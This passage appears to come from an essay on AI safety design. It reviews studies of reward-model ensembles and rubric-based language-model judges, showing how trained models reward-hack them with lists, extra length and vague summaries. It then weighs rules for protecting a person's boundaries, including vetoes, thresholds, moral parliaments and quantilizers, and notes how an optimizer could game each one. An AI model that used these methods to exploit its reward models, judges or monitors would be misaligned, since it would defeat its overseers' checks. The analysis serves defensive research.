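The mean ranks answer A higher, although one model gives it a very low score. The other two ways of combining the scores rank B higher. If each model could score an answer only 0 for "flag" or 1 for "pass", the minimum would be 1 exactly when no model flagged the answer, so taking the minimum would be equivalent to the any-flag rule.

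### An early success for the minimum

Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested all three combinations in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a set-up introduced by Leo Gao and colleagues. A 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model replaced human raters. It labelled pairs of answers to about 46,000 prompts, and the researchers used these labels to train much smaller reward models, mostly with 44 million parameters. Because the gold model could score any answer, they could see when the quality of the answers began to fall. In one version they flipped 25% of the labels, since human raters often disagree at about that rate.

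Each ensemble had five reward models, which started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same data. They differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples.

Coste and colleagues sampled up to 12,500 answers per prompt in their best-of-n experiments. All three ways of combining the reward models did better than the average single model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance-penalized score showed no overoptimization, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

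Overoptimization was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. Without a drift penalty, the minimum and the variance-penalized score reduced it but didn't stop it. Adding a small penalty of β = 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, which reduced quality considerably.

The disagreement among the five reward models suggests why. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times while the language model trained on their mean score, but only by about 20% when it trained on the variance-penalized score. Training on the mean apparently led to answers that some reward models overrated and others did not.

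Coste and colleagues argue that using the ensemble's minimum score prevents overoptimization as long as at least one reward model doesn't overestimate the answer. This is the coverage condition for carvings, stated in terms of scores.

### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues asked what happens when no member meets that condition. They pretrained five networks from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, each with a different seed. Fine-tuning each network with five more seeds gave them 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks, which were summarizing Reddit posts, acting as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries consistent with the article. For the first two tasks, the reward models learned from human preferences.

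On familiar data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, they matched the human preference between two Reddit summaries 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of these models each chose the best of 16 new summaries, they picked the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretrained network and 40% of the time if they didn't. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement. This is another case of underspecification, and an ensemble can make use of the disagreement.

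The researchers compared ensembles of five models that shared a pretrained network with ensembles of five models that each had their own. These are the results for Reddit summaries at the largest size, with the best of 64 answers chosen. A larger reward model judged how often the chosen summary beat one from the starting model.

| Reward used to choose | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
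| Shared pretraining, mean | 87.3% |
| Separate pretraining, mean | 90.0% |
| Separate pretraining, minimum | 88.3% |

Varying the reward models' pretraining helped more than changing how their scores were combined. Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the minimum score was worse overall than the alternatives, though it still beat using a single model in these experiments. For ensembles of the smallest reward models with separate pretraining, the minimum did slightly better than the mean on the Reddit task (72.7% against 72.1%).

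During reinforcement learning, scores from the larger reward model used as a judge sometimes fell while the training reward rose. This happened most with single reward models and least with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. Evaluation with Google's PaLM 2, which hadn't seen the preference data, showed more of this decline.

Eisenstein and colleagues also read the outputs and found patterns that no ensemble prevented. In the assistant task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparison data were lists. After training, roughly 50% of the model's answers were lists. The Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. The news summaries became short and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary is less likely to contradict the article.

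All the reward models in the ensemble gave high scores to these habits, so no combination of their scores could have discouraged them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the models' scores tend to differ near the border between good and bad answers. But optimization moves the outputs far from the training data, where the models may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

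The source of the labels probably accounts for much of the difference. Coste and colleagues introduced mistakes by flipping labels at random. These flips have no consistent pattern, so they may mislead models with different seeds in different ways. When human labellers slightly favour longer summaries, every model learns that preference, and training then takes it to an extreme.

The studies also measured success differently. Coste and colleagues used the gold model's score as the true quality of an answer, so if that model gave higher scores to lists, an answer full of lists counted as a real improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues could notice the lists because they compared the outputs with answers that people had preferred.

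They also point out a difference in training. Coste and colleagues recorded drift and quality as training went on, so at any given amount of drift, longer training might have found an answer that exploited the reward more. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a new model roughly to convergence for each size of penalty. In the best-of-n tests, however, Coste and colleagues sampled up to 12,500 answers and Eisenstein and colleagues at most 64, so a weaker search there doesn't explain the more optimistic result.

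The size of the reward models may explain why taking the minimum score had mixed results. Most of Coste and colleagues' models were smaller than Eisenstein and colleagues' smallest, and the minimum did relatively well with small models in both studies. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that high variance was a bigger problem for small models. When individual scores are unreliable, it makes sense to distrust an answer that one model scores low. With better models, the lowest score may more often be one model's mistake.

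In both studies, ensembles helped with errors that differed between their members. The second study is the better guide to boundary carvings because it used human labels, and people would also have to supply the judgements about Ana.

### Disagreement as a weak warning

An ensemble could also provide warnings if its members disagreed about the answers they were likely to get wrong. Gleave and Irving (2022) had already found a discouraging result on this in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They wanted to save human effort by asking people only about the most informative pairs of summaries. Their program repeatedly drew 16 pairs at random and requested a label for the one that looked most informative, for example because the ensemble disagreed about it most. After 4,096 labels, the resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen pairs.

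To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human raters with a reward model trained on all the human data, so that they knew the correct prediction for each pair. The correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained no more than about 13% of the variation in error. They suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained network, and Eisenstein and colleagues' results with separate pretraining later supported this.

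More diverse models would still leave a gap, as Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove. Write judge j's score for an answer as its true quality q plus the judge's error e_j. For any number h,

q + e_j = (q − h) + (e_j + h).

Neither the judges' scores nor the disagreement between them can reveal an error that all the judges share. If an answer were worse by h and every judge overrated it by h more, all the scores would be the same. Detecting a shared error requires outside evidence, such as a check by people, or further assumptions about how the judges err.

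Shared errors also limit what extra judges can add. If the errors of J judges have an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as reliable as that of

J ÷ (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. With the same correlation, a hundred judges would be worth only about 1.8.

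Another experiment compared ways of combining scores from five reward models, each of which scored 32 attempts at each school mathematics problem. Choosing the attempt with the highest mean score gave a correct answer on 10% of problems, compared with 10.8% for the highest minimum score and 7.5% for the best single reward model. With only 120 test problems, no combination differed reliably from the mean, though ensembles of five chose better than single reward models on average. The model that wrote the attempts was tiny and solved only about 3% of the problems it tried, so the experiment doesn't show how well the minimum would work with a strong model.

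### A scale from the mean to the minimum

Designers don't have to choose between the mean and the minimum. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula that includes both as extremes:

combined score = −β × ln(average of e^(−R/β) over the models).

One way to derive it is to imagine an opponent who can shift weight towards the lowest-scoring models but is penalized for doing so, more heavily when β is larger. The result approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β shrinks. The variance-penalized score with λ = 1/(2β) equals this result if the scores are normally distributed and approximates it otherwise.

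Hahami and colleagues consider ten reward models, of which eight give a suspicious answer a high score and two flag it. If the eight score it 1 and the two score it −1, the mean is 0.6 and the minimum is −1.

| β | Full formula | Variance-penalized score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.60 |

At β = 0.1, the variance penalty lowers the score far below the lowest score any model gave. It can also reduce an answer's score when one model rates the answer higher. If four models score an answer 1 and a fifth scores it 3, a penalty with λ = 1 gives 0.76, which is lower than if all five had scored it 1.

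The work is purely theoretical, but it suggests that the minimum gives weak results because it discards every score except the lowest, as the any-flag rule does by design.

### Cheaper ensembles and repeated rounds

Running several reward models takes a lot of memory and time. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, gave one network three scoring layers and used the lowest of the three scores. During reinforcement learning, this worked about as well as three complete reward models. They again evaluated the results with a larger gold model, so the experiment couldn't show whether the shared network caused shared mistakes of the kind that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

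A compromise is to share one network but give each ensemble member its own small set of trainable weights, using a technique called LoRA. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), a comparison found these ensembles more effective against reward hacking than ones that vary only the scoring layer. This fits the earlier evidence that members need to differ in more than their last layer.

Coste and colleagues had left open whether ensembles would still help if developers kept collecting new labels. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of training. In each round they gathered preferences about the latest model's answers, trained a new reward model and then trained the language model again. They tried several ways of using the reward models from earlier rounds, including taking the mean or minimum of their scores and averaging their weights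 to make a single model.

In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, overoptimization tended to shrink from round to round, but a little remained after the fourth with every method. Keeping the preference data from all rounds helped a lot, which makes sense because new labels can correct a mistake that every existing reward model shares. They used a 410-million-parameter language model and simulated raters, so their result may not hold for much larger models or human raters.

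*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward where the models disagree or where human ratings vary widely. For a boundary system, widely varying ratings could mean that people draw the boundary in different places, which further training would not resolve.

### Language models as judges

Developers now often replace the reward model with a general language model that checks an answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. This is closer to how a system might apply written definitions of a boundary. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way to answer medical and scientific questions. A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the rewards in some runs, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. Three frontier models from different companies,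 none of them used in training, then checked the results.

At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share of that credit that all three outside judges rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge in much the same way.

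The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but both made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. The most common mistake, at about a third of cases, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. A panel of such judges could therefore share many errors even if its members came from different developers.

A stronger judge also couldn't make up for what the rubric left out. Even when the model was trained with the stronger judge, judges using the rubric preferred it to the original model, while judges without the rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. In Ana's case, the corresponding failures are a judge misapplying the phone carving and a register lacking a carving for the arrangements she depends on.

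Several methods try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random criteria at each training step, and *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training. A system that forbids any action flagged by at least one definition of a boundary could use repaired definitions, but it couldn't safely leave out definitions at random when it checks an action.

### From scoring answers to vetoing actions

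A reward ensemble only ranks answers, so best-of-n sampling returns the least bad one even if all five models score every candidate badly. A system that forbids anything flagged by even one definition would reject them all. A mistaken low score may therefore lead a chatbot to give a slightly worse answer, whereas a mistaken flag makes a useful action impossible. Designers can't use the small losses from taking the minimum score in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests to estimate how much usefulness would be lost with a veto.

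The benefits are also hard to transfer to Ana's case. A rise in the win rate from 85% to 90% is a clear success for a chatbot, but the win rate is an average over many prompts. Ana needs the system to avoid every serious violation, and its average can improve even if it fails to avoid the same rare violation every time.

How designers use the boundary definitions may matter more than how they combine them. Best-of-n sampling resembles a system that proposes plans and discards those the definitions flag, without learning from the result. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, taking the minimum reward across the ensemble held up under best-of-n sampling but was not enough on its own under reinforcement learning. If the same holds for boundary definitions, using them only to check plans is safer than also training the system on the refusals. Designers may find this restriction hard to maintain,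 since refused plans are an obvious source of training data.

The problem of shared errors in reward model ensembles applies most directly here, since none of Ana's four original carvings counts the message to her friend as a violation. But carvings may share fewer mistakes than reward models that differ only by seed, because those models all estimate the same preferences from the same labels, while the body carving and the phone carving protect different things.

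Some of this advantage disappears if one language model applies all the definitions, because it can make the same mistake with each. Suppose every definition permits a change only if Ana asked for it and understood what it would do. If the model approves changes that meet only one of these conditions, then under every definition it would let the system delete a hospital appointment that Ana had asked it to remove by mistake.

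Designers who do train on the flags could keep a separate judge out of the training, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, and compare its verdicts with the others'. The separate judge could still veto actions as long as the system never learned from those vetoes, so Ana would lose no protection. If the other judges flagged fewer plans over time while the separate judge flagged as many as before, the system would probably be learning to get past the judges it trained with.

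## Weaker rules that keep part of the protection

Designers who can't accept a rule that sometimes forbids every action can choose from several weaker ones. They can compare these rules by asking whether each always leaves the system something to do, whether the system can gain by redrawing or renaming the boundary, and whether the protection holds when the system searches many plans for the highest score. The any-flag rule resists redrawing and renaming, but it can forbid every action in emergencies such as the gas leak. When the system searches many plans, the rule protects Ana only from harms that at least one carving flags.

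### Asking before acting

When an action is flagged, the system could pause and ask somebody instead of refusing. Asking the affected person hardly weakens the any-flag rule, because her free consent removes the flag. Asking an overseer protects her less. If Ana's nurse approves a repairer's visit, Ana still hasn't agreed to it, and the system is relying on the nurse's view that the crossing is acceptable.

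The system also has to decide when a question is worth asking. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, describes a predictor that reports a range of probabilities instead of a single number. A guardrail can then use the top of the range to choose between deploying an output, abstaining and deferring to somebody else. Heitzig leaves the cut-offs open. If designers accept a 5% risk of a violation, they could set them like this:

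| Predicted risk of a violation | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | act |
| 1% to 30% | ask |
| 20% to 40% | don't act |

A range as wide as 1% to 30% could arise because the carvings treat Ana's phone differently, and she can help settle which treatment is right. Heitzig thinks such ranges are appropriate when it is unclear how to read a safety specification.

An estimate can also change the risk it describes. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an AI how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors read the answer too. Either 10% or 90% would become accurate once the AI announced it. By choosing between these answers, the AI would make a decision for the founder, much as a system that picks its own carving makes one for Ana.

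Heitzig removes the choice by fixing the range with a rule. In the simplest case, the calculation starts from the probability if nobody receives an answer. It then finds the probability if people heard that number, recalculates using the result, and repeats this until the number stops changing. The reported range runs from the first number to the last. Suppose Ana has a 40% chance of missing a rescheduled appointment if nobody gives her an estimate. Hearing "40%" would make her more careful and lower the chance to 30%, hearing "30%" would lower it to 25%, and the numbers would approach 20%. The system reports 20% to 40%. This shortcut assumes that a higher announced risk never produces a lower actual one, and that announcing a range has no effect more extreme than announcing the numbers inside it.

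If 64% of harmless actions are flagged, as in the earlier example, a system that proposes 200 of them a day would ask Ana 128 questions. Answering them at a minute each would take her more than two hours, and she would probably start agreeing without reading them.

Sometimes no answer comes in time. Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* describes someone who unexpectedly gets tickets to a big game, then vaguely remembers promising to help a friend, Petunia, paint her house that afternoon, and has no way to contact her. Ana's system is in the same position if she is asleep when the gas alarm sounds. Treating silence as refusal brings back the any-flag rule whenever nobody replies, while treating it as consent lets the system get permission by asking when nobody is awake. Designers could instead decide in advance what silence means for each kind of action, which requires them to judge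 which crossings are worse. For instance, they could decide that a repairer may enter after a gas alarm but that nobody may delete an appointment.

A system that chooses how to word a request for permission, when to make it and whom to ask will tend to find the combination most likely to get a yes. Designers can set all three in advance instead. But the system still wouldn't ask about harms that don't count as violations under any of the definitions, so it would have Ana's bus stop dropped without telling anyone.

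### Ignoring small risks

A weaker rule could also ignore flags from carvings with little weight, or refuse an action only if its total probability of being a violation exceeds some threshold t. Philosophers have debated such thresholds as a way to apply absolute moral prohibitions under uncertainty. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, explains that thresholds are appealing because the alternatives forbid too much or too little. An absolute rule against breaking promises would forbid every act if any chance of a violation were enough, because you might always have forgotten a promise that the act breaks. It would forbid almost nothing if it applied only when you were certain of a violation.

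The trouble is that risks below the threshold can add up to one above it. Tarsney presents an example from Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. Two skiers are going down a mountain on different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot him. You believe that you ought to kill a deliberate attacker to save others but must never kill an innocent person, and you don't know whether either skier realizes what he is doing. Suppose the threshold is 10%, and each skier independently has an 8% chance of being innocent. Shooting either one is permissible. But the chance that at least one is innocent is

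1 − 0.92² ≈ 15%,

so shooting both is forbidden. This violates a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is permissible to do A whether or not you do B, and to do B whether or not you do A, it should be permissible to do both. Huemer finds the same problem in criminal justice. A court may require strong evidence in every trial, but a system that convicts enough people will almost certainly punish some who are innocent.

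An optimizer would make this much worse by looking for profitable actions just below the threshold. Fifty actions that each have an independent 4.9% chance of violating Ana's boundary would all pass a threshold of 5%, but the chance of at least one violation would be about 92%.

Defenders of thresholds have offered several replies. Tarsney addresses the complaint that any particular threshold is arbitrary, using the possible promise to Petunia. Suppose that, apart from any duty, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. Keeping a promise is better than either, and breaking one is worse than either. If the chance that you promised is 50%, the two choices compare as follows:

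| Chance of an outcome at least this good | Paint | Go to the game |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 50% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% |
| A promise kept | 50% | 0% |

Painting is at least as likely as the game to reach every level and more likely to reach some, which decision theorists call stochastic dominance. At 49%, the game has a 51% chance of an outcome worth at least 20, against 49% for painting, so dominance no longer rules out the game. This gives a principled threshold of 50%. Tarsney admits that this threshold seems far too lax for serious wrongs, such as punishing the innocent, and says other principles could require more caution. By itself, the threshold would let Ana's system delete an appointment even if doing so had a 49% chance of violating her boundary.

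For the skiers, Tarsney proposes judging each choice separately, so that if either shot is permissible, both are. He acknowledges the awkward result that killing both skiers with a single bullet is forbidden if it is your only option, because that one choice is above the threshold, but permissible if you could also have shot them one at a time. Such a rule is especially unsuitable for a machine that can divide a boundary crossing into small steps.

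One alternative is to limit the total risk a system may take over its lifetime. Tarsney objects that one person could then be forbidden to take a risk that someone else may take, just because she had already used up her "moral risk budget". This seems unfair to a person, but it is less troubling for an AI system, since its makers are responsible for everything that it and its copies do. Some defenders of thresholds instead apply them separately to each possible victim. This permits both shots, because neither skier has more than an 8% chance of being innocent, but it doesn't help when Ana is the victim every time.

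Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, proves more generally that if a rule considers only an act's own risk, and allows some risks but forbids others, then in a sufficiently varied world it will give different verdicts on the same acts depending on whether they are described one by one or together. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects similarly to ignoring improbable states of the world, and adds that anyone who ignores them becomes indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. With a threshold, people can therefore once again change the verdict by redescribing the acts. A threshold also doesn't guarantee a permitted action, because the risks of entering and of waiting could both exceed it.

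### Choosing the least bad flagged action

Lee-Stronach shows that rules that compare the available acts can avoid these problems. One of them ranks acts by how wrong they are and considers their benefits only to break ties. It could work for carvings as follows:

1. Give each action a severity under each carving, with 0 for no flag.
2. Find the action or actions whose worst severity across the carvings is lowest.
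3. Among those, choose the one that scores highest on the task.

If at least one action has no flags, its worst severity is 0, so the system chooses from the same permitted set as under the strict rule and keeps that rule's guarantee. If every action has a flag, the system can still choose one, but preventing more admissions can never make up for a more severe crossing.

But minimizing the worst severity can lead to strange choices. Suppose gas has already built up in Ana's home and a repairer would arrive too late to prevent most of the harm. In this table, an action's regret under a carving is how much worse it is than the best action available under that carving.

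| Action | Severity for her body | Severity for her home | Worst severity | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter | 8 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Wait | 9 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

A system that minimizes the worst severity enters, because the worst severity is 8 if it enters and 9 if it waits. A system that minimizes the largest regret waits, because entering would be a serious intrusion and hardly help. Minimizing regret seems better here.

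But regret depends on which other actions are available. Suppose the system could also have a robot break through the wall to let the gas out, with a severity of 2 for Ana's body and 9 for her home. The lowest available severity for her body is now 2, so the largest regret becomes 6 for entering, 7 for waiting and 9 for breaking the wall. The system now enters, although the only change was a new option that it rejects. An optimizer that generates its own options could exploit this by adding one that makes its preferred action look better. Minimizing the worst severity doesn't have this weakness, since each action's worst severity stays the same whatever else is available.

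Both methods also depend on a common scale of severity, as does taking the minimum of several reward scores. If designers doubled all the severities for Ana's home in the original table, both methods would recommend waiting. Whoever sets the scale can therefore change the decision, even though a system can't gain by adding copies of a carving.

A weaker rule still needs to account for the severity of a violation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* quotes a case by the philosopher Frank Jackson in which a physician, Jill, is treating a patient for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely, but the other will kill him, and she can't tell which is which. Jill should clearly prescribe drug A, even though it is certainly not the best of the three. For the same reason,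 an action that is a slight violation under every definition of the boundary may be better than one that is a grave violation under a single definition.

Search remains a problem because an action that none of the boundary definitions counts as a violation has a severity of 0. The bus plan therefore still ranks above the text message asking Ana for permission.

### Giving carvings votes

Designers could give each definition of a boundary influence in proportion to its plausibility, instead of letting any one of them block an action. The closest model is the "moral parliament", a proposal for people unsure which moral theory is true. Nick Bostrom suggested it, and *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) sets it out formally. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to how much you believe it. The delegates bargain and vote, and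 you do what they decide.

Newberry and Ord's preferred voting method gives each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Even a party with 60% of the seats has a reason to look for a compromise, because an option it hates might still win. To prevent an option that almost everyone dislikes from winning by luck, the delegates are led to believe that a lottery will decide, and they bargain and vote accordingly, but the option with the most votes wins.

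Their example is Kira, who is choosing dinner:

| Kira's belief | Moral view | Permitted dinners |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Only human welfare counts | Pork pie |
| 30% | The welfare of vertebrates counts | Linguine with clams |
| 10% | The welfare of all animals counts | Lentil curry |
| 20% | Eating pork is always wrong | Linguine or curry |

If she follows the single most plausible view, she orders the pork pie. If she picks the option most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably settle on the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

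Under the any-flag rule, the phone carving gives the same flag to texting Ana and deleting her appointments, which is one of the rule's oddest results. Bargaining in a parliament could fix this, because that carving's delegates could stop opposing ordinary texts in return for votes against deletions. A vote also always produces a decision. Splitting a carving into ten wordings doesn't give it more votes if the wordings share its seats.

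But the delegates for the phone carving could lose a vote that matters greatly to Ana. If they hold ten of a hundred seats and the other delegates need nothing from them, the others can outvote them and let the system delete the appointment, which the any-flag rule would forbid.

The result can also depend on the order of votes, so a system can search for an order that produces the plan it wants. Suppose three equally large groups of delegates rank three plans A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with two-thirds of the vote. A system that wants C can put A against B first, so that A wins and then loses to C. If it wants A, it can start with B against C. Designers could let the parliament consider all plans at once, but other difficulties remain. Newberry and Ord explain that if the parliament treats decisions separately, it may choose a sequence that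 every theory considers worse than another sequence. Considering a whole lifetime of decisions together removes this problem but makes the task impossibly complex. They also concede that fully specifying the parliament may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

### Permitting only what resembles approved examples

The rules so far allow any action the carvings don't rule out. Yudkowsky prefers the reverse, allowing only approved kinds of plan. The AI would use what he calls conservative concepts, which cover little beyond the examples people gave. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* gives the example of an AI that has seen twenty burritos and makes a twenty-first that is very similar to them. Its designers don't need to show it a poisoned burrito labelled "bad", because it would be too unlike the examples.

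This helps with harms that nobody has listed. No one gave Ana's system an example of persuading a bus company to drop a stop, so it wouldn't do that, even though none of her first four definitions of the boundary counts it as a violation.

The approach depends on what counts as similar. A poisoned burrito can look identical to a safe one, so Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* recommends comparing the things themselves instead of their images. It applies the same idea to plans, so an AI that needs a burrito should prefer to buy ingredients and cook them, as people usually do, rather than build microscopic machines that assemble one. In Ana's case, the message cancelling her lifts looks like many approved messages, and deleting her hospital appointment looks like deleting a duplicate entry, so the system would have to compare what happens to Ana afterwards. Whoever chooses the features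 to compare can therefore make a harmful act count as a familiar one.

Paul Christiano questioned whether similarity is the right measure. In a comment on Arbital, he found it more natural to assign probabilities to possible meanings of "burrito" and make whatever is most likely to be one. Yudkowsky doubted that the two approaches are equivalent. In another comment, Christiano (2016) wrote that it is critical to distinguish different versions of the problem. In one, the AI has to extend a concept to new cases as people intended. In another, people have a test for burritos that they could actually run, so the AI only has to avoid mistakes. Boundaries seem closer to the first version, which is harder, since no test settles whether Ana's phone is part of her.

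A system that follows approved examples closely would often have no approved action to take in a new situation. During a gas leak, for example, it could only wait unless its designers had included emergencies among the examples. Searching only approved kinds of plan is safer than searching every plan that isn't banned, but the system will still favour the approved plan that reduces admissions the most, whether or not it helps Ana.

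### Limiting the search

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits how hard a system searches. It starts from a base distribution γ, which gives the probability of each action under some familiar way of behaving, such as a careful human assistant's. Designers choose a fraction q. The quantilizer keeps the highest-scoring actions that have total probability q under γ, then picks one at random in proportion to γ. With q = 1 it imitates the assistant, and as q approaches 0 it approaches an ordinary optimizer.

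Because it keeps only a fraction q of the probability, the quantilizer can make any action at most 1/q times as likely as before. So for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution.

If the assistant violates Ana's boundary once in 100,000 actions and q = 0.01, the quantilizer does so at most once in 1,000. The designers don't have to specify which actions count as violations, so the bound holds for every definition of the boundary, including one nobody has thought of, and the system can't evade it by redescribing an action.

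In the earlier example with 100 harmful and 100,000 harmless permitted plans, an ordinary optimizer picked a harmful one about 58% of the time. If every plan is equally likely under the base distribution, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks one about 3.7% of the time, and the bound guarantees at most 10%. A random choice would be harmful 0.1% of the time, so even this limited search makes a harmful choice more likely.

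*When to use quantilization* examines a related problem in which a teacher's reward function leaves out some possible failures. It assumes the teacher won't leave out mistakes she often makes herself. It finds quantilization best if some fairly common actions do much better than imitation, and otherwise recommends imitation. The paper also warns that because actions can cause astronomical harm, even a small probability multiplied by 100 may be unacceptable.

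Repeated decisions weaken the protection. If a system quantilizes each of sixty steps separately with q = 0.5, a particular harmful sequence can become up to 2⁶⁰ (about a billion billion) times as likely as under the base distribution. The system could therefore postpone Ana's treatment one day at a time even if no human assistant ever would. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes that costs are independent. Quantilizing whole plans keeps the factor at 1/q but requires a base distribution over whole plans.

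A quantilizer can act whenever its base distribution includes an action, and designers can combine it with the any-flag rule by removing flagged actions before it chooses. If the carvings flag a share f of what the assistant would do, the remaining actions become more likely, and the bound on harms that no carving flags becomes

1 / (q(1 − f)) times their rate under the base distribution.

With q = 0.01 and f = 64%, the factor rises from 100 to about 278. The system never makes a flagged crossing, and it is much less likely than an ordinary optimizer to choose a harm that the carvings miss. But if the carvings flag everything the assistant would do, f is 100% and the system again has no permitted action.
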